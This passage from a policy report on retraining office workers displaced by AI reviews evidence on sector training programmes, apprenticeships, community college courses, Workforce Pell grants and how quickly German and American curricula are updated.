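The best-known failure to copy a programme followed the success of the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California. In the 1980s, the centre taught job skills from the first day instead of starting people in remedial classes, and it worked closely with local employers. It was one of four sites in the Minority Female Single Parent Demonstration, a randomised trial for single mothers, and the only one with large earnings gains. *What's Known About the Effects of Publicly-Funded Employment and Training Programs* cites this trial as a sign that a programme's success can depend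 on how its staff run it.

The Department of Labor then funded copies of the programme elsewhere, and the research organisation MDRC tested them in a randomised trial with young people. Even the sites that followed the original most closely did not raise employment or earnings over four and a half years, apart from an early gain for women that faded.

VIDA, a newer programme in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas, followed Project QUEST's model. It helped more people earn college credits and qualifications but had no significant effect on earnings after three years. Brookings expected gains to appear later because those qualifications usually raise pay. Project QUEST's earnings gains weren't significant until the fourth year, so three years was too soon to judge VIDA.

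Copying these programmes is difficult partly because employers' trust is local. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff say that it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track regional demand for skills. A new programme can't get either from a manual. It can copy a syllabus, but the syllabus may become outdated. Per Scholas taught people to repair and refurbish computers in the early 2000s, but by the 2010s it had moved on to a wider range of IT skills.

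Even within one organisation, results can vary widely. Tax records show large differences between Year Up's sites, although Straight Talk on Evidence praises the "remarkable robustness" of the programme's effects across them. Chetty and colleagues estimate that true effects at the nine sites in the main trial had a standard deviation of $7,000 a year. A site one standard deviation below the average would have raised earnings by only about $2,600. In one city, the gain grew from $3,781 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $13,247 for those who enrolled in 2022, while in another it stayed at about $6,800.

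Across all its sites, Year Up's earnings gain rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. Chetty and colleagues suggest that staff may have learned from experience. If so, a trial of a new copy may measure the programme when it is least effective. But the 2007 group's earnings were measured in 2009, during a deep recession, which may explain part of the difference.

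Towards Employment and Madison Strategies built essentially new sector programmes for WorkAdvance, and both raised earnings in the second year. St. Nick's had ten years' experience of vocational training and worked in the same city as Per Scholas, but it trained people for environmental clean-up work and had little effect. Experience doesn't guarantee success, and a poor choice of industry may be hard to overcome.

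Even a successful programme can grow only as fast as employers are willing to take more people. Year Up costs about $28,290 per person, of which employers pay $16,700 in fees for interns, according to Arnold Ventures. To double in size, it would need twice as many internships and teachers. The conservative research institute AEI reports that nearly all sector programmes serve at most a few thousand people a year. Chetty and colleagues obtained records from Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST covering about 84,000 people outside the trials between 2007 and 2023, or roughly 5,000 a year for all three programmes combined.

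A large expansion could also leave graduates competing for the same jobs. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help for young jobseekers came largely at the expense of other jobseekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. They expect sector programmes to cause less of this displacement because the programmes concentrate on industries that are short of staff. Such shortages would be harder to rely on if AI reduced hiring in many industries at once.

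Roodman and Massenkoff still think the best programmes deserve more money. Anthropic's summary of their review recommends rapidly expanding a leading programme for one specific group and measuring the results. This would test whether the programme can grow without losing its effect, which can't be determined from the existing trials.

### Apprenticeships

An apprenticeship links training to a job even more closely, because the apprentice is an employee from the first day. *Workforce Development in the US* (Holzer, 2025) describes it as a contract that binds employer and worker for the period of training. The employer usually pays lower wages during training and gets a trained worker, while the apprentice gets a job with rising pay. The contract also makes it harder for competitors to hire the apprentice away, so the employer has more reason to teach skills that other firms want.

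The American evidence is promising but weaker than the evidence for sector programmes. Among WIOA participants, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* finds the best results for employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships. But employers presumably pick the applicants who impress them in interviews, and the study's matching can't account for that. Unlike other trainees, apprentices also already have a job when their training ends.

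The number of training places depends on employers, and few American firms offer any. *Why the U.S. Fails at Worker Training*, from the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, attributes this to the high cost. *Escaping The Backrooms Of Workforce Development*, an opinion piece from Gap Letter, adds that the country has almost no system for organising apprenticeships outside the building trades. It argues that apprenticeships are unlikely to expand quickly enough to deal with job losses from AI.

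Subsidies can increase the number of apprenticeships. France, which made large payments for each apprentice, more than doubled participation to a million people in five years, according to Work Shift's report on a paper by the policy researcher Rachel Lipson. Much of the growth was in higher education. Lipson warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway.

Apprenticeships are also least available when workers need them most, because a firm that has stopped recruiting has little reason to take apprentices. AI could have the same effect without a recession. If software does the simple tasks beginners used to do, an apprentice brings in less for the employer during training, and the employer needs a larger subsidy to take one on.

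### How well they would suit displaced office workers

A 45-year-old claims clerk is too old for Year Up but could apply to a programme for adults, and she would probably pass its screening easily. She would need little teaching about office behaviour, but she might benefit from a course that employers helped to design and from someone who could introduce her to an industry where she knows nobody.

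The clerk's gain would probably be smaller than in the trials, because she has better alternatives than the participants did. People in Per Scholas's earlier trial earned about $13,800 on average in the year before they enrolled, in 2025 prices. Suppose a sector programme leads to a job at $36,000. Someone who would otherwise earn $27,000 gains $9,000 a year, but the clerk, who could find work at $34,000 without any training, gains only $2,000. If she used to earn $40,000, the new job still pays $4,000 less than her old one.

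The jobs these courses lead to may also pay too little for experienced workers. Fewer than 15% of the people offered a place at Year Up earned more than $20 an hour 18 months later, or about $41,600 a year full-time. Wages have risen since that trial in the mid-2010s, and some graduates will have moved up, but a senior claims adjuster or an accountant would still take a large pay cut. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff warn that sector programmes were not designed for such professionals, who could need years of study to regain their old pay. Project QUEST's longer route into nursing may suit some of them better, if they can afford to study for that long.

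The choice of industry is another problem. One of the successful programmes in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, run by Jewish Vocational Service in Boston, trained people for clerical and medical office jobs. Year Up and Per Scholas have relied heavily on IT. These kinds of work are now among the most exposed to AI, so a displaced clerk could train for a job that soon changes in the same way as her old one. Year Up's gain for people who enrolled in 2022 was still about $9,100, but that figure is based on 2024 earnings and can't reflect any later fall in junior hiring.

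## Long and short courses for adults who have lost a job

Most unemployed Americans who go back to study enrol at a local college, without a sector programme or a WIOA voucher. Leung and Pei (2023), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, followed people in Ohio who claimed unemployment benefit between 2004 and 2011. Nearly 88,000 enrolled at public colleges and technical centres after losing their jobs, while 27,000 trained through WIA. About a third of the WIA trainees also studied at these colleges, so the two groups overlap.

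At her local college, a claims clerk who has lost her job could take a course of a few weeks, such as one in drawing blood, or spend two years training as a nurse. The short course lets her earn again soon, but perhaps at lower pay than before. The long one may lead to a better job, but she has to live on reduced earnings for two years first.

### The cost of studying at 35 and at 55

Researchers measure the lock-in effect as the earnings gap between people on a course and similar people who didn't enrol. The gap can outlast the course, because graduates still have to find work. In the randomised trial of the US Workforce Investment Act, trainees took about six months after finishing to start a job.

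Suppose two claims clerks, aged 35 and 55, can each start a job at $34,000 now and plan to retire at 65. A 12-week course would cost each of them $7,800 in lost pay, and a grant would cover the fees. On a two-year course, each could earn $12,000 a year from part-time work, so they would lose $44,000 in pay and owe $6,000 in fees. The yearly raise they need to break even is

$$\text{raise} = \text{cost} \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

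where $n$ is the number of working years left after the course and $r$ is the discount rate, here 3%. Ignoring interest during the course, the results are:

| | 12-week course | Two-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $7,800 | $50,000 |
| Raise needed at 35 | $400 a year | $2,700 a year |
| Raise needed at 55 | $900 a year | $7,100 a year |

If a year of study raises pay by 10%, the two-year course adds about $7,100 a year and the 12-week course about $1,100. The 35-year-old then gains roughly $80,000 over her career from the long course and $14,000 from the short one. The 55-year-old only breaks even on the long course and gains less than $2,000 from the short one.

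If neither clerk could have found work during the first year, the long course costs only $28,000, and the 55-year-old needs a raise of $4,000 a year instead of $7,100.

### What happened to students in Ohio

Leung and Pei studied about 71,000 people who enrolled at a community college or technical centre within two years of losing their jobs, which only about 4% of claimants did. They paired each student with someone of the same sex who had lost a job in the same quarter and had the same answer to whether they had worked in manufacturing. Among the people who met these criteria, they chose the one with the most similar estimated chance of enrolling, based on age, race, job tenure, local unemployment and three years of earnings before the layoff.

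The researchers also matched people on their earnings between layoff and enrolment. Students waited an average of 11 months to enrol, and by then many other claimants had found work. When the researchers left out those months, they were comparing people who were still struggling with people who had already recovered, and the estimated effect changed from a gain of 6% to a loss of 4%.

The students earned less than their matches for about two years. In the third and fourth years they earned $348 a quarter more, or about 6%. Leung and Pei treat this as a minimum because their comparison group leaves out people who enrolled later, and those people tended to be doing worse. Their upper estimate is $488, or 9%. Matching can't rule out that the students were more determined than their matches. But some of the matches may have stayed away from college because they expected their old employer to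 take them back, which would make the gain look too small.

The size of the lock-in effect depended on the kind of course:

| Students | Effect on earnings, years 1–2 | Effect on earnings, years 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Community colleges | −6% | +6% |
| Technical centres | −22% | +10% |
| WIA trainees at either | −33% | +4% |

Technical centres mostly teach one occupation, and their students were much more likely to finish with a credential. Their courses seem to have left less time for work but paid off better afterwards. The WIA trainees also finished more often than other students, but over half of these trainees came from manufacturing. Among all students, former manufacturing workers gained 2% by years three and four, compared with 9% for the rest. The former manufacturing workers moved to a new industry more often, so their gains may have taken longer to appear.

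A gain of $348 a quarter is about $1,400 a year, a small part of what experienced workers lose when they are displaced. Most of the gain came from extra weeks of work. Students worked 7.9 weeks a quarter and the matched workers 7.3, while weekly pay was almost the same. Four years after enrolment, the whole gain came from people who had moved to a different industry, especially healthcare.

Pay did improve later for the earliest students, whom Leung and Pei could follow for ten years. By then, these students earned 13% more than their matches overall, and those with jobs earned 6% more than matches with jobs. At that rate, the average student recovers the cost of studying eight years after enrolling, so someone who enrols at 55 would be 63. Society, which also pays the subsidies, recovers its costs after 14 years.

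The gains also varied with the year of the layoff. People who lost their jobs in 2006 and 2007, and looked for work during the Great Recession, had gained almost nothing after three to four years. Those laid off in 2010 and early 2011 gained 8% to 12%. This fits the WIOA records, where training seemed to help most when people enrolled in a slump and finished after it.

### Which subjects paid

The Ohio students took a mix of courses, and only 26% earned a credential within four years. An older study from Washington State shows how much the choice of subject can matter. Jacobson and colleagues examined 65,000 workers who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994. About 15% of them completed at least one community college course, earning credits worth 0.6 of an academic year on average.

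A full year of credits raised earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. In the more quantitative vocational and academic subjects, the gains were 14% for men and 29% for women. Other courses showed little sign of raising earnings, yet they made up about half of men's completed credits and nearly two thirds of women's. Men who earned a qualification gained no more than their individual courses would predict, so someone who has to leave early for a job may still benefit.

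Jacobson and colleagues also compared the benefits of a year of college with its costs. The table shows the return on each dollar, with future earnings discounted at 4% a year:

| Students | Return to the student | Return to society |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | $3.88 | $2.04 |
| Men 35 and over | $2.27 | $1.34 |
| Women under 35 | $4.52 | $2.04 |
| Women 35 and over | $3.05 | $1.49 |

Benefits exceeded costs for every group, but only narrowly for older men. Full-time study appeared to reduce older workers' earnings by 75% while it lasted. Jacobson and colleagues counted only half of such losses as a cost of studying, since some students may have enrolled because their job search was going badly. Counting the whole loss lowers society's return on older men's courses from 6.5% a year to 3.9%. The subject studied makes a bigger difference. The return was about 8% a year for older men who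 took quantitative courses and negative for those who took other courses.

A college could therefore help displaced workers a lot by steering them towards the right courses. It would need current evidence, because the subjects that raised earnings in the 1990s are a poor guide to the work that will remain for people after AI automation. Jacobson and colleagues also warn against assuming that new students would gain as much as past ones. The people who enrolled were probably those who expected to gain most, and larger subsidies would attract others with less to gain.

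### Long retraining in Germany and Denmark

Germany offers unemployed adults much longer retraining, called *Umschulung*, which leads to a full vocational qualification in a new occupation. It usually takes about two years, a third shorter than an ordinary apprenticeship. Kruppe and Lang (2018), in *Labour market effects of retraining for the unemployed*, used administrative records to match participants with similar unemployed people. After a long period in which training kept participants from taking jobs, retraining raised their chance of having a job by about 20 percentage points.

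In Ohio, the difference four years after enrolment was seven points. The German courses are more intensive, and German employers often insist on a recognised qualification, so a certificate may improve job prospects more there than in the United States. Selection could also explain part of the gap.

Two Danish studies deal with selection more convincingly. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) studied workers who could no longer do their old jobs after a physical injury at work. They compared workers whose vocational training qualified them to enter a bachelor's programme with workers whose training didn't, which let them separate the effect of studying from the effect of being the kind of person who chooses to study. Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, where they earned 25% more than before the accident. The degrees they chose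 built on their work experience and led to less physical jobs.

That is a far better result than any American programme has achieved for displaced workers. But an injured builder who would otherwise live on disability benefits gives up few wages by studying, while a displaced clerk may have to turn down a $34,000 job. Denmark also gives students and people out of work more income support than the United States does. Still, the study shows that experienced adults can learn a new occupation and earn well in it. It also found that too few middle-aged workers retrained, even though the gains would have justified the cost.

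The other study, *What Works for the Unemployed?* by Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023), covers classroom training in general, not only long courses. It uses the fact that Danish job centres assign people to caseworkers almost at random, and that some caseworkers send many more people to training than others do. Training raised employment by 25% two years after job loss. An ordinary comparison of trainees with non-trainees missed this effect, apparently because the people who trained had worse prospects to begin with. The gains were larger for people whose old work was easy to move abroad. These workers resemble people displaced by automation in that their old occupation may have little work left to offer.

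### Pell Grants for short courses

The European evidence favours long courses, but the United States has just begun to subsidise shorter ones. Pell Grants used to cover only courses of at least 15 weeks and 600 hours, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Since July 2026, a new version, Workforce Pell, has paid for courses that last at least 8 but under 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of teaching. Education Week (2026) reports that the grant for a course just under 15 weeks long is $4,310. The final rule from the U.S. Department of Education (2026) allows people who already have a bachelor's degree to apply, which could help displaced office workers.

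Both the state governor and the federal education department must approve each course for Workforce Pell Grants. At least 70% of students must complete the course within one and a half times its normal length, and at least 70% of those who finish must have a job 180 days later. A course can therefore meet both targets if as few as 49 of every 100 students finish and have a job at that point. Courses lose their funding if they miss these targets in two years out of three, according to NCAN's *Final Workforce Pell Grant Regulations Issued*.

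Like the job figures that states collect under WIOA, these targets don't show how much difference a course makes. An earnings test that begins in 2030 has the same weakness. Under this test, a course's fees can't exceed its graduates' median earnings minus 150% of the poverty line for a single person. If the poverty line is $16,000 and graduates earn $28,000, the college can charge up to $4,000. A clerk whose pay has dropped from $40,000 to $28,000 would still help the course pass. The rule also admits courses for occupations that are in demand but not well paid.

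The scheme has started slowly. *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify* (Nadworny, 2026) reports that only 12 states had set up a way for colleges to apply by the end of June. The first approval came on 4 August, for a 14-week course in Iowa that trains emergency medical technicians. Iowa had put forward nine of the 20 courses its colleges submitted, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Education Secretary McMahon visits Iowa to roll out federal Workforce Pell Grant* (2026), while EdNC, an education news site, reports that Pennsylvania had approved two of 40. *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training* (Dey, 2026) reports that five Texas colleges had approval by mid-October for nine courses, which train people for jobs such as pharmacy technician, welder and power line worker. In late November, three Michigan courses were still waiting for federal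 approval, according to *3 Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant* (Kozlowski, 2026).

A course must also have run for a year to qualify, so the grants can't help the first students on a course for a new kind of job.

Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect large gains from short courses. In previous experiments with Pell Grants for these courses, more people enrolled and finished, but their longer-term employment and earnings did not improve, according to the trade magazine Technical Education Post. Cost had evidently kept some people from enrolling. In the community college research that Leung and Pei review, two-year degrees raise earnings by about 18% to 26% compared with no degree, while shorter credentials have mixed effects, with better results in healthcare.

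Workforce Pell could still help people reach longer qualifications, because its courses must count as credit towards at least one certificate or degree. The clerk could train as a nursing assistant in 14 weeks, start earning, and return later to qualify as a nurse. She would spread the lock-in effect over several shorter periods, but she would have to find the time and money to go back each time.

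## How quickly colleges and vocational schools change what they teach

Workforce Pell can pay only for courses that colleges already run, and those courses may not match the jobs available. A college may have too few places in a growing field, so a displaced claims clerk who wants to become a nurse finds the course full. Other courses have places but may be out of date, so a clerk who enrols in office administration may spend a term learning software that few employers still use. Colleges may solve one of these problems faster than the other, because adding places requires money, teachers and rooms, while updating a course requires someone willing to rewrite it.

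Mabe (2025), in *Community College Labor Market Responsiveness in Technician Occupations*, distinguishes between how fast colleges react when demand changes and how well their courses match the jobs at a given moment. Mabe cites Georgetown University research that found a poor match in the United States. In 283 of 565 local job markets, at least half of all certificates and two-year degrees would have to be in different fields to match the jobs expected by 2031. This doesn't show that colleges react slowly, since an old mismatch can persist even if colleges respond to every new change. The job forecasts may also prove wrong.

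### From an employer's request to the first graduates

Before an American college can run a new course, somebody has to design it, find teachers and equipment, and often get approval from a state agency or an accreditor, a body that vouches for the quality of colleges. Students then have to hear about the course and choose it.

It is easier to measure how long Germany takes to update its apprenticeships, because each one follows a single, legally binding national curriculum. Apprentices typically spend three or four days a week at a firm and the rest at a vocational school. Germany recognised 327 apprenticeship occupations in 2022, according to *Training regulations and how they are developed* (2025), a guide from BIBB, the country's federal institute for vocational training.

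If German insurers want their apprentices to learn how to check decisions made by AI, they first have to persuade other employers that the curriculum needs changing. They then agree with the trade unions on an outline covering the job title, the length of training, the type of exam and the skills to learn. Employers and unions apply jointly to a federal ministry, which instructs BIBB to draw up the new curriculum. Experts from firms draft the part that apprentices learn at work, while vocational teachers write a matching plan for the schools. BIBB's board, on which employers, unions, the federal government and the states have equal votes, must then approve the draft. After a legal check, the new curriculum takes effect on 1 August.

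BDA's *Mehr Effizienz und Agilität bei der Ordnung von Berufen* (2025), a position paper from the German employers' confederation, gives a duration for each stage. Some of these are targets or recommended limits, so actual revisions can take longer:

| Stage | Smooth revision | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and unions agree an outline | a few months | 2 years |
| Experts draft, the board approves, ministries check | 1 year | 2 years, for a new occupation |
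| Firms and schools prepare | 6 months | 6 months |
| Apprentices train | 3 years | 3½ years |
| **Request to first graduates** | **about 5 years** | **8 years** |

When the process goes smoothly, the apprenticeship itself takes three of the five years. Halving the time for drafting and preparation would save only nine months. Unemployed adults in Germany retrain in about two years, so the first of them could finish about four years after the request. For a 12-week course, nearly all the delay comes before teaching starts, so faster approval would help much more.

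BDA blames several participants for delays. Some industries have argued for years over an outline. Board decisions have tended to pile up in December, which leaves schools little time before August. The justice ministry has sometimes asked for changes after the experts had finished. BDA represents employers, who have an interest in quicker procedures, but its paper criticises employers as well as the ministries. It doesn't propose dropping the requirement that everyone agree, which BIBB calls the consensus principle. Consensus takes time, but firms may be more willing to teach a curriculum that their own representatives helped to write.

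### Whether places follow jobs

American colleges can expand a field without a national agreement. Researchers disagree, at least at first sight, about how much they do so.

The most encouraging result is in *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023), which found that when demand for a four-year college's graduates in a subject rose by 1%, the number of degrees it awarded in that subject rose by about 1.3%. The response was generally larger over longer periods, then levelled off. The researchers measured demand using online job adverts from 2010 to 2017 and data on where each college's former students live. For example, chemistry graduates of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County often move to Baltimore, Washington or New York, so adverts in those cities count towards the demand for its chemistry degrees.

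Grosz (2018), in *Do Postsecondary Training Programs Respond to Changes in the Labor Market?*, studied California's community colleges, which enrol 2.6 million students a year. When an occupation's share of employment grew by one percentage point over a decade, its share of the colleges' degrees and certificates grew by only 0.47 points. More students enrolled in the growing fields, but Grosz found no sign that colleges added class sections or hired more teachers for them.

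*Student Demand and the Supply of College Courses* (Light, 2024) uses the online catalogues of more than 450 universities, with 24 million class sections. A section is one class that meets at a set time, so a popular economics course may have several. When student demand for a field changed by 10%, universities changed the number of courses by 2.6% and the number of sections by 6%.

All these researchers face the problem that colleges can influence the job market as well as respond to it. If a college opens a large nursing programme, local hospitals may hire more nurses, and a simple comparison would make the college look responsive to a change that it caused. The researchers therefore predict local demand from national trends. In its basic form, the prediction for area $a$ is

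$$\text{predicted growth}_a = \sum_i \text{share}_{a,i} \times \text{national growth}_i$$

where $\text{share}_{a,i}$ is industry $i$'s share of local jobs at the start. Suppose the drug industry employs 20% of chemists in one city and 5% in another, and it grows by 10% nationally. It then adds 2% to predicted demand for chemists in the first city and 0.5% in the second. No single college can have caused a national boom, so if chemistry degrees grow more in the first city, demand is the likely reason. The method can still mislead if colleges in cities with large drug companies were already expanding chemistry for other reasons.

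### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies use different units. Conzelmann and colleagues compare percentage changes, while Grosz compares changes in shares. Suppose an occupation's share of employment grows from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase. Grosz's estimate implies that its share of community college awards would rise by 0.47 percentage points. If that share began at 1%, it would grow by 47%, nearly as much as the employment share. If it began at 4%, it would grow by only 12%. So the 0.47 figure doesn't mean that community colleges respond a third as strongly as the four-year colleges in the other study.

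The studies also measure different parts of the response. Colleges can award more degrees in a subject without adding anything, as long as more students want it and classes have empty seats. Conzelmann and colleagues found little change in the number of class sections at the colleges where they could count them, which suggests that classes grew. Colleges also relied more on teachers without permanent posts. Light found that the number of sections did increase, but less than demand, and regards the results as consistent with those of Conzelmann and colleagues.

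Combining these two studies gives a rough estimate of how class sizes change. If employers' demand for a subject rises by 10%, students take about 13% more credits in it. By Light's estimate, the university then adds about 8% more sections. A class of 30 would grow to between 31 and 32 students, which is hardly noticeable. But after several such increases, the room is full or the university limits who can take the subject, for example by requiring high grades. That requirement could keep out adults whose last grades are mediocre and 20 years old.

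Students therefore seem to respond fairly well to changes in job demand, while colleges mostly fit them into existing classes. This works poorly in fields where an extra student costs a lot. Conzelmann and colleagues found no response to demand in the most expensive third of subjects. Engineering is among the more expensive subjects, although some branches are cheaper. Community colleges responded less in manufacturing occupations than in others. Less selective universities, which most displaced adults would find easier to get into, responded much more than selective ones, possibly because they had more empty seats.

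Cheaper tuition for students in shortage fields may achieve little if classes are full, and funding extra places may achieve little if students don't want them. Grosz found that cosmetology, hairdressing and childcare rose from 5% to over 10% of all vocational awards at California's community colleges between 1993 and 2010. Employment of nursing and home health aides grew strongly over the same period, but awards for that work didn't, possibly because the jobs didn't pay enough to attract students.

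Universities are even slower to cut courses than to add them. Light found that course supply responded less when demand for a field was falling, especially at public universities. If AI reduces junior hiring in a field, students may leave it well before universities move teachers and rooms to other subjects.

### How current the teaching is

A college that expands a course may still teach old material. In *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, Biasi and Ma (2025) compared about two million American syllabuses with 20 million academic articles to measure how recent the knowledge taught in each course was.

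They first count how often each syllabus and article uses terms from a long list of academic topics. Terms that appear almost everywhere get little weight, so a course doesn't score badly for covering the basics. They then calculate how similar each syllabus is to each article. The similarity is 0 if the two share no terms, and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. The course's score is

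$$\text{closeness to new research} = \frac{\text{average similarity to recent articles}}{\text{average similarity to older articles}}$$

The cutoff for recent articles depends on how quickly knowledge in the field advances. A 2020 computing course that teaches Julia, a programming language from 2009, should score higher than one that teaches the much older Visual Basic. To use invented figures, the Julia course might have an average similarity of 0.12 to recent articles and 0.10 to older ones. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 1.2. If the Visual Basic course has averages of 0.06 and 0.10, it scores 0.6. A long or wordy syllabus gains no advantage, because length and wordiness affect both averages in much the same way.

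Courses differ widely in how new their content is. To move a syllabus from the bottom quarter to the top quarter on this measure, a teacher would have to replace about 79% of its content with newer knowledge. Much of the variation is between courses that different people teach at the same university. A course's score stays fairly stable until someone new takes over, then rises sharply. Teachers who publish more research teach newer material.

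Biasi and Ma tested whether newer material helps students by linking syllabuses from seven public universities in Texas to students' grades, degrees and later earnings. Students there can read last term's syllabus when they register, but not the new one, so they can't choose a course because the teacher has just updated it. This makes it much less likely that the results reflect stronger students picking more modern courses.

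Students whose courses were one standard deviation closer to new research were 4% more likely to graduate and 11% more likely to go on to graduate study. They earned 3% more in the first three years after graduating and 7% more in the next three. The effect on graduation was largest for students of average ability and those who had transferred from two-year colleges, while the effect on earnings was largest for students from richer families. A teacher who rewrites a course may also prepare better or teach it with more enthusiasm, so the new material may not account for the whole gain.

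These results are weak evidence about training for a particular job, because they measure how close courses are to research rather than to what employers need. A course on insurance claims could be completely up to date without resembling any journal article. The syllabuses also come only from four-year institutions, while most displaced workers who return to study attend community colleges or technical schools.

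Light measures employers' needs more closely by comparing the wording of course descriptions with that of job descriptions. Between 2013 and 2023, the average university course moved towards job descriptions by only about 0.06 of a standard deviation. Nearly all of this change came from new courses, since universities rarely rewrote existing ones. Of the upper-level courses offered in 2022–23, 65% were at least ten years old and so long predated ChatGPT. Catalogue descriptions probably understate the change, because a teacher can replace old software with an AI tool without changing the course's description.

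New content therefore seems to come mainly with new courses and new teachers. That is a problem for community colleges if, as in California, they expand a field by filling existing classes, because they can then train many more people without bringing in anyone who knows the newer methods. An experienced worker who teaches part-time might help more than a researcher, but none of these studies measures that.

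### New technology in German apprenticeships

*Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) compares the wording of 756 German apprenticeship curricula from 1971 to 2021 with the texts of important American patents. It tests whether occupations close to a new technology updated their training sooner.

Vocational curricula did change in response to new digital technology, but slowly. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed to the technology was about a third more likely to update its curriculum in a given year. Updates became noticeably more common only about 20 years after the technology was patented. Most of that time probably passed before firms were using the technology widely, because a patent often comes years before a product that ordinary workplaces can buy, so the lag doesn't mean that apprentices learn methods 20 years older than those their employers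 use. The lag is also a poor forecast for AI, since software can spread much faster than new machinery.

Curricula that changed had been in place for 15.3 years on average. This understates the usual wait, because some curricula never changed during the period. In an average year, only 3.8% changed. If every curriculum had the same chance of changing each year, the average wait would be about 26 years. Curricula for larger occupations changed more often. The curriculum for industrial clerks, who handle purchasing and orders among other things, dated from 1978 and didn't change until 2002. The new version added electronic purchasing, standard office software and more teamwork.

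BDA points out that firms can teach apprentices the latest tools without waiting for the curriculum to be revised, because the regulations set minimum standards and avoid naming particular technologies. But apprentices at a firm with old equipment may never see those tools, and they enter the job market with the same certificate as apprentices from a more modern firm.

There is little sign yet that AI has made curriculum revisions more frequent. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, reports that seven updated apprenticeships took effect in Germany in autumn 2025. Germany modernised 123 between 2011 and 2022, or about ten a year, according to BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training. One year's figure is weak evidence, and some existing curricula may be broad enough to cover AI tools. BDA, the German employers' confederation, maintains that a new technology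 such as AI can prompt a revision but should never be the only reason for one. It wants quicker procedures for small changes when employers and unions agree.

Apprentices who trained under an updated curriculum earned up to 3.3% more over their first five years at work than people who had trained for the same occupation under the old one, relative to the trend in occupations whose curriculum didn't change. The gain reached 5.5% in occupations with high exposure to new technology. Salomons and colleagues found no change in the apprentices' schooling, age or sex that could explain this. But the gain appeared only from the third year's intake onwards. Some firms had permission to keep using the old curriculum for a time, and others may have been slow to teach the new one. The delay adds two years to the wait between an employer's request and graduates who earn noticeably more.

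### Workers trained before the change

Faster updates have a cost for people who already work in the occupation. Salomons and colleagues followed workers who had spent at least five years in it when the curriculum changed, and compared them with workers in occupations without a change:

| Age when the curriculum changed | Effect on daily wage after five years |
|---|---|
| 24–34 | no clear effect |
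| 35–44 | −2.2% |
| 45–54 | −3.3% |
| 55–65 | −9.7% |

The technology may have caused some of these losses. The loss for the oldest group shrank to 7.5% when the researchers adjusted for each occupation's exposure to new technology. But the new curriculum can also speed up the use of the technology, because an employer with young staff who can run a new machine has more reason to buy one. Firms whose main apprenticeships had changed invested about 7% more than similar firms in the first year of the new training and 13% more in the second.

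Until the 1980s, each apprentice machinist in Germany learned to cut metal parts on one kind of manual machine. Computer-controlled machines combined drilling, turning and milling, and their operators had to write and correct programs. In 1987, Germany introduced a new curriculum for machinists with at least eight weeks of programming and 26 weeks of practice on non-manual machines.

Firms could have taught these skills earlier, but most apparently hadn't. A transition period let them keep the old curriculum, and only 45% of apprentices who started in 1987 trained under the new one. A year later the share was 89%. Many firms had to send apprentices to special training centres, and some small firms seem to have stopped taking apprentices for a while. The first machinists with the new training graduated at the start of 1991.

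Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018), in *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change*, studied how this affected about 9,000 machinists who qualified between 1984 and 1989. They compared the machinists with mechanics who trained in the same firms in the same years but assembled metal parts and didn't need the new machines. Over more than 25 years, the machinists lost a total of about 70% of one year's earnings. For someone earning €30,000 a year, that would be €21,000, or roughly 3% of their pay each year.

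Most of these machinists were still in their twenties when the first graduates of the new course arrived. Few were out of work for long. Their wages grew more slowly, apparently because they missed promotions, and many moved to other occupations, including low-paid service jobs. The mechanics in the comparison didn't face computer-controlled machines, so some of the machinists' loss may have come from the machines rather than from competition with the new graduates.

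This result is compatible with the finding that workers under 35 lose nothing when a curriculum changes, because that finding is an average over hundreds of updates, many of them minor, and covers only five years. The machinists' reform introduced an entirely new way of working, and Janssen and Mohrenweiser could add up small losses over most of a career. People who had only just qualified also had less experience to offset the newcomers' skills than workers with five years in the job.

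Offering existing workers the part of the new curriculum they missed is more promising than keeping the old curriculum. Keeping it would not have protected the machinists for long, because firms were already buying the machines, and it would have denied new apprentices the gains from better training. The machinists had missed eight weeks of programming and some months of practice, far less than a second apprenticeship. The material a vocational school adds when it updates a course is in effect a syllabus for upskilling people who took the old one. Janssen and Mohrenweiser explain why few might take up such training: workers with full-time jobs give up more by training than apprentices do, and firms may find it cheaper to hire new graduates.

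### Whether to teach for the next job or the next thirty years

If a course takes years to change, and the job changes again before the first students finish, colleges might do better to teach lasting skills that are useful in many occupations, such as maths, clear writing and negotiation. Machine programming was useful to many metalworking firms, but only in one kind of work. According to Janssen and Mohrenweiser, better software had made the machines much easier to program by around 2000. Apprentices who learned programming in the first years of the new curriculum therefore had a scarce skill for perhaps ten years of a career of more than forty.

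The argument for occupational training is that people have to get a first job before they can benefit from being adaptable. Employers paid German apprentices more for up-to-date skills, and general education alone doesn't qualify anyone to work as a nurse. General courses aren't necessarily safer from AI either. If AI is best at replacing the codified knowledge in textbooks, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, students of an academic subject may lose more than apprentices with three years of practice at work. Some broad courses also do little to raise pay. In the Washington State study, displaced workers gained from quantitative subjects but little from other courses.

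The better choice depends partly on how long the student will go on working. Suppose an occupational course raises pay by 10% in the first year, but the advantage shrinks by one percentage point a year until it disappears. A broader course raises pay by only 4%, but the gain lasts. Ignoring discounting, the totals as a share of a year's pay are:

| Age at the end of the course | Occupational course | Broader course |
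|---|---|---|
| 25, with 40 years left to work | 55% | 160% |
| 55, with 10 years left to work | 55% | 40% |

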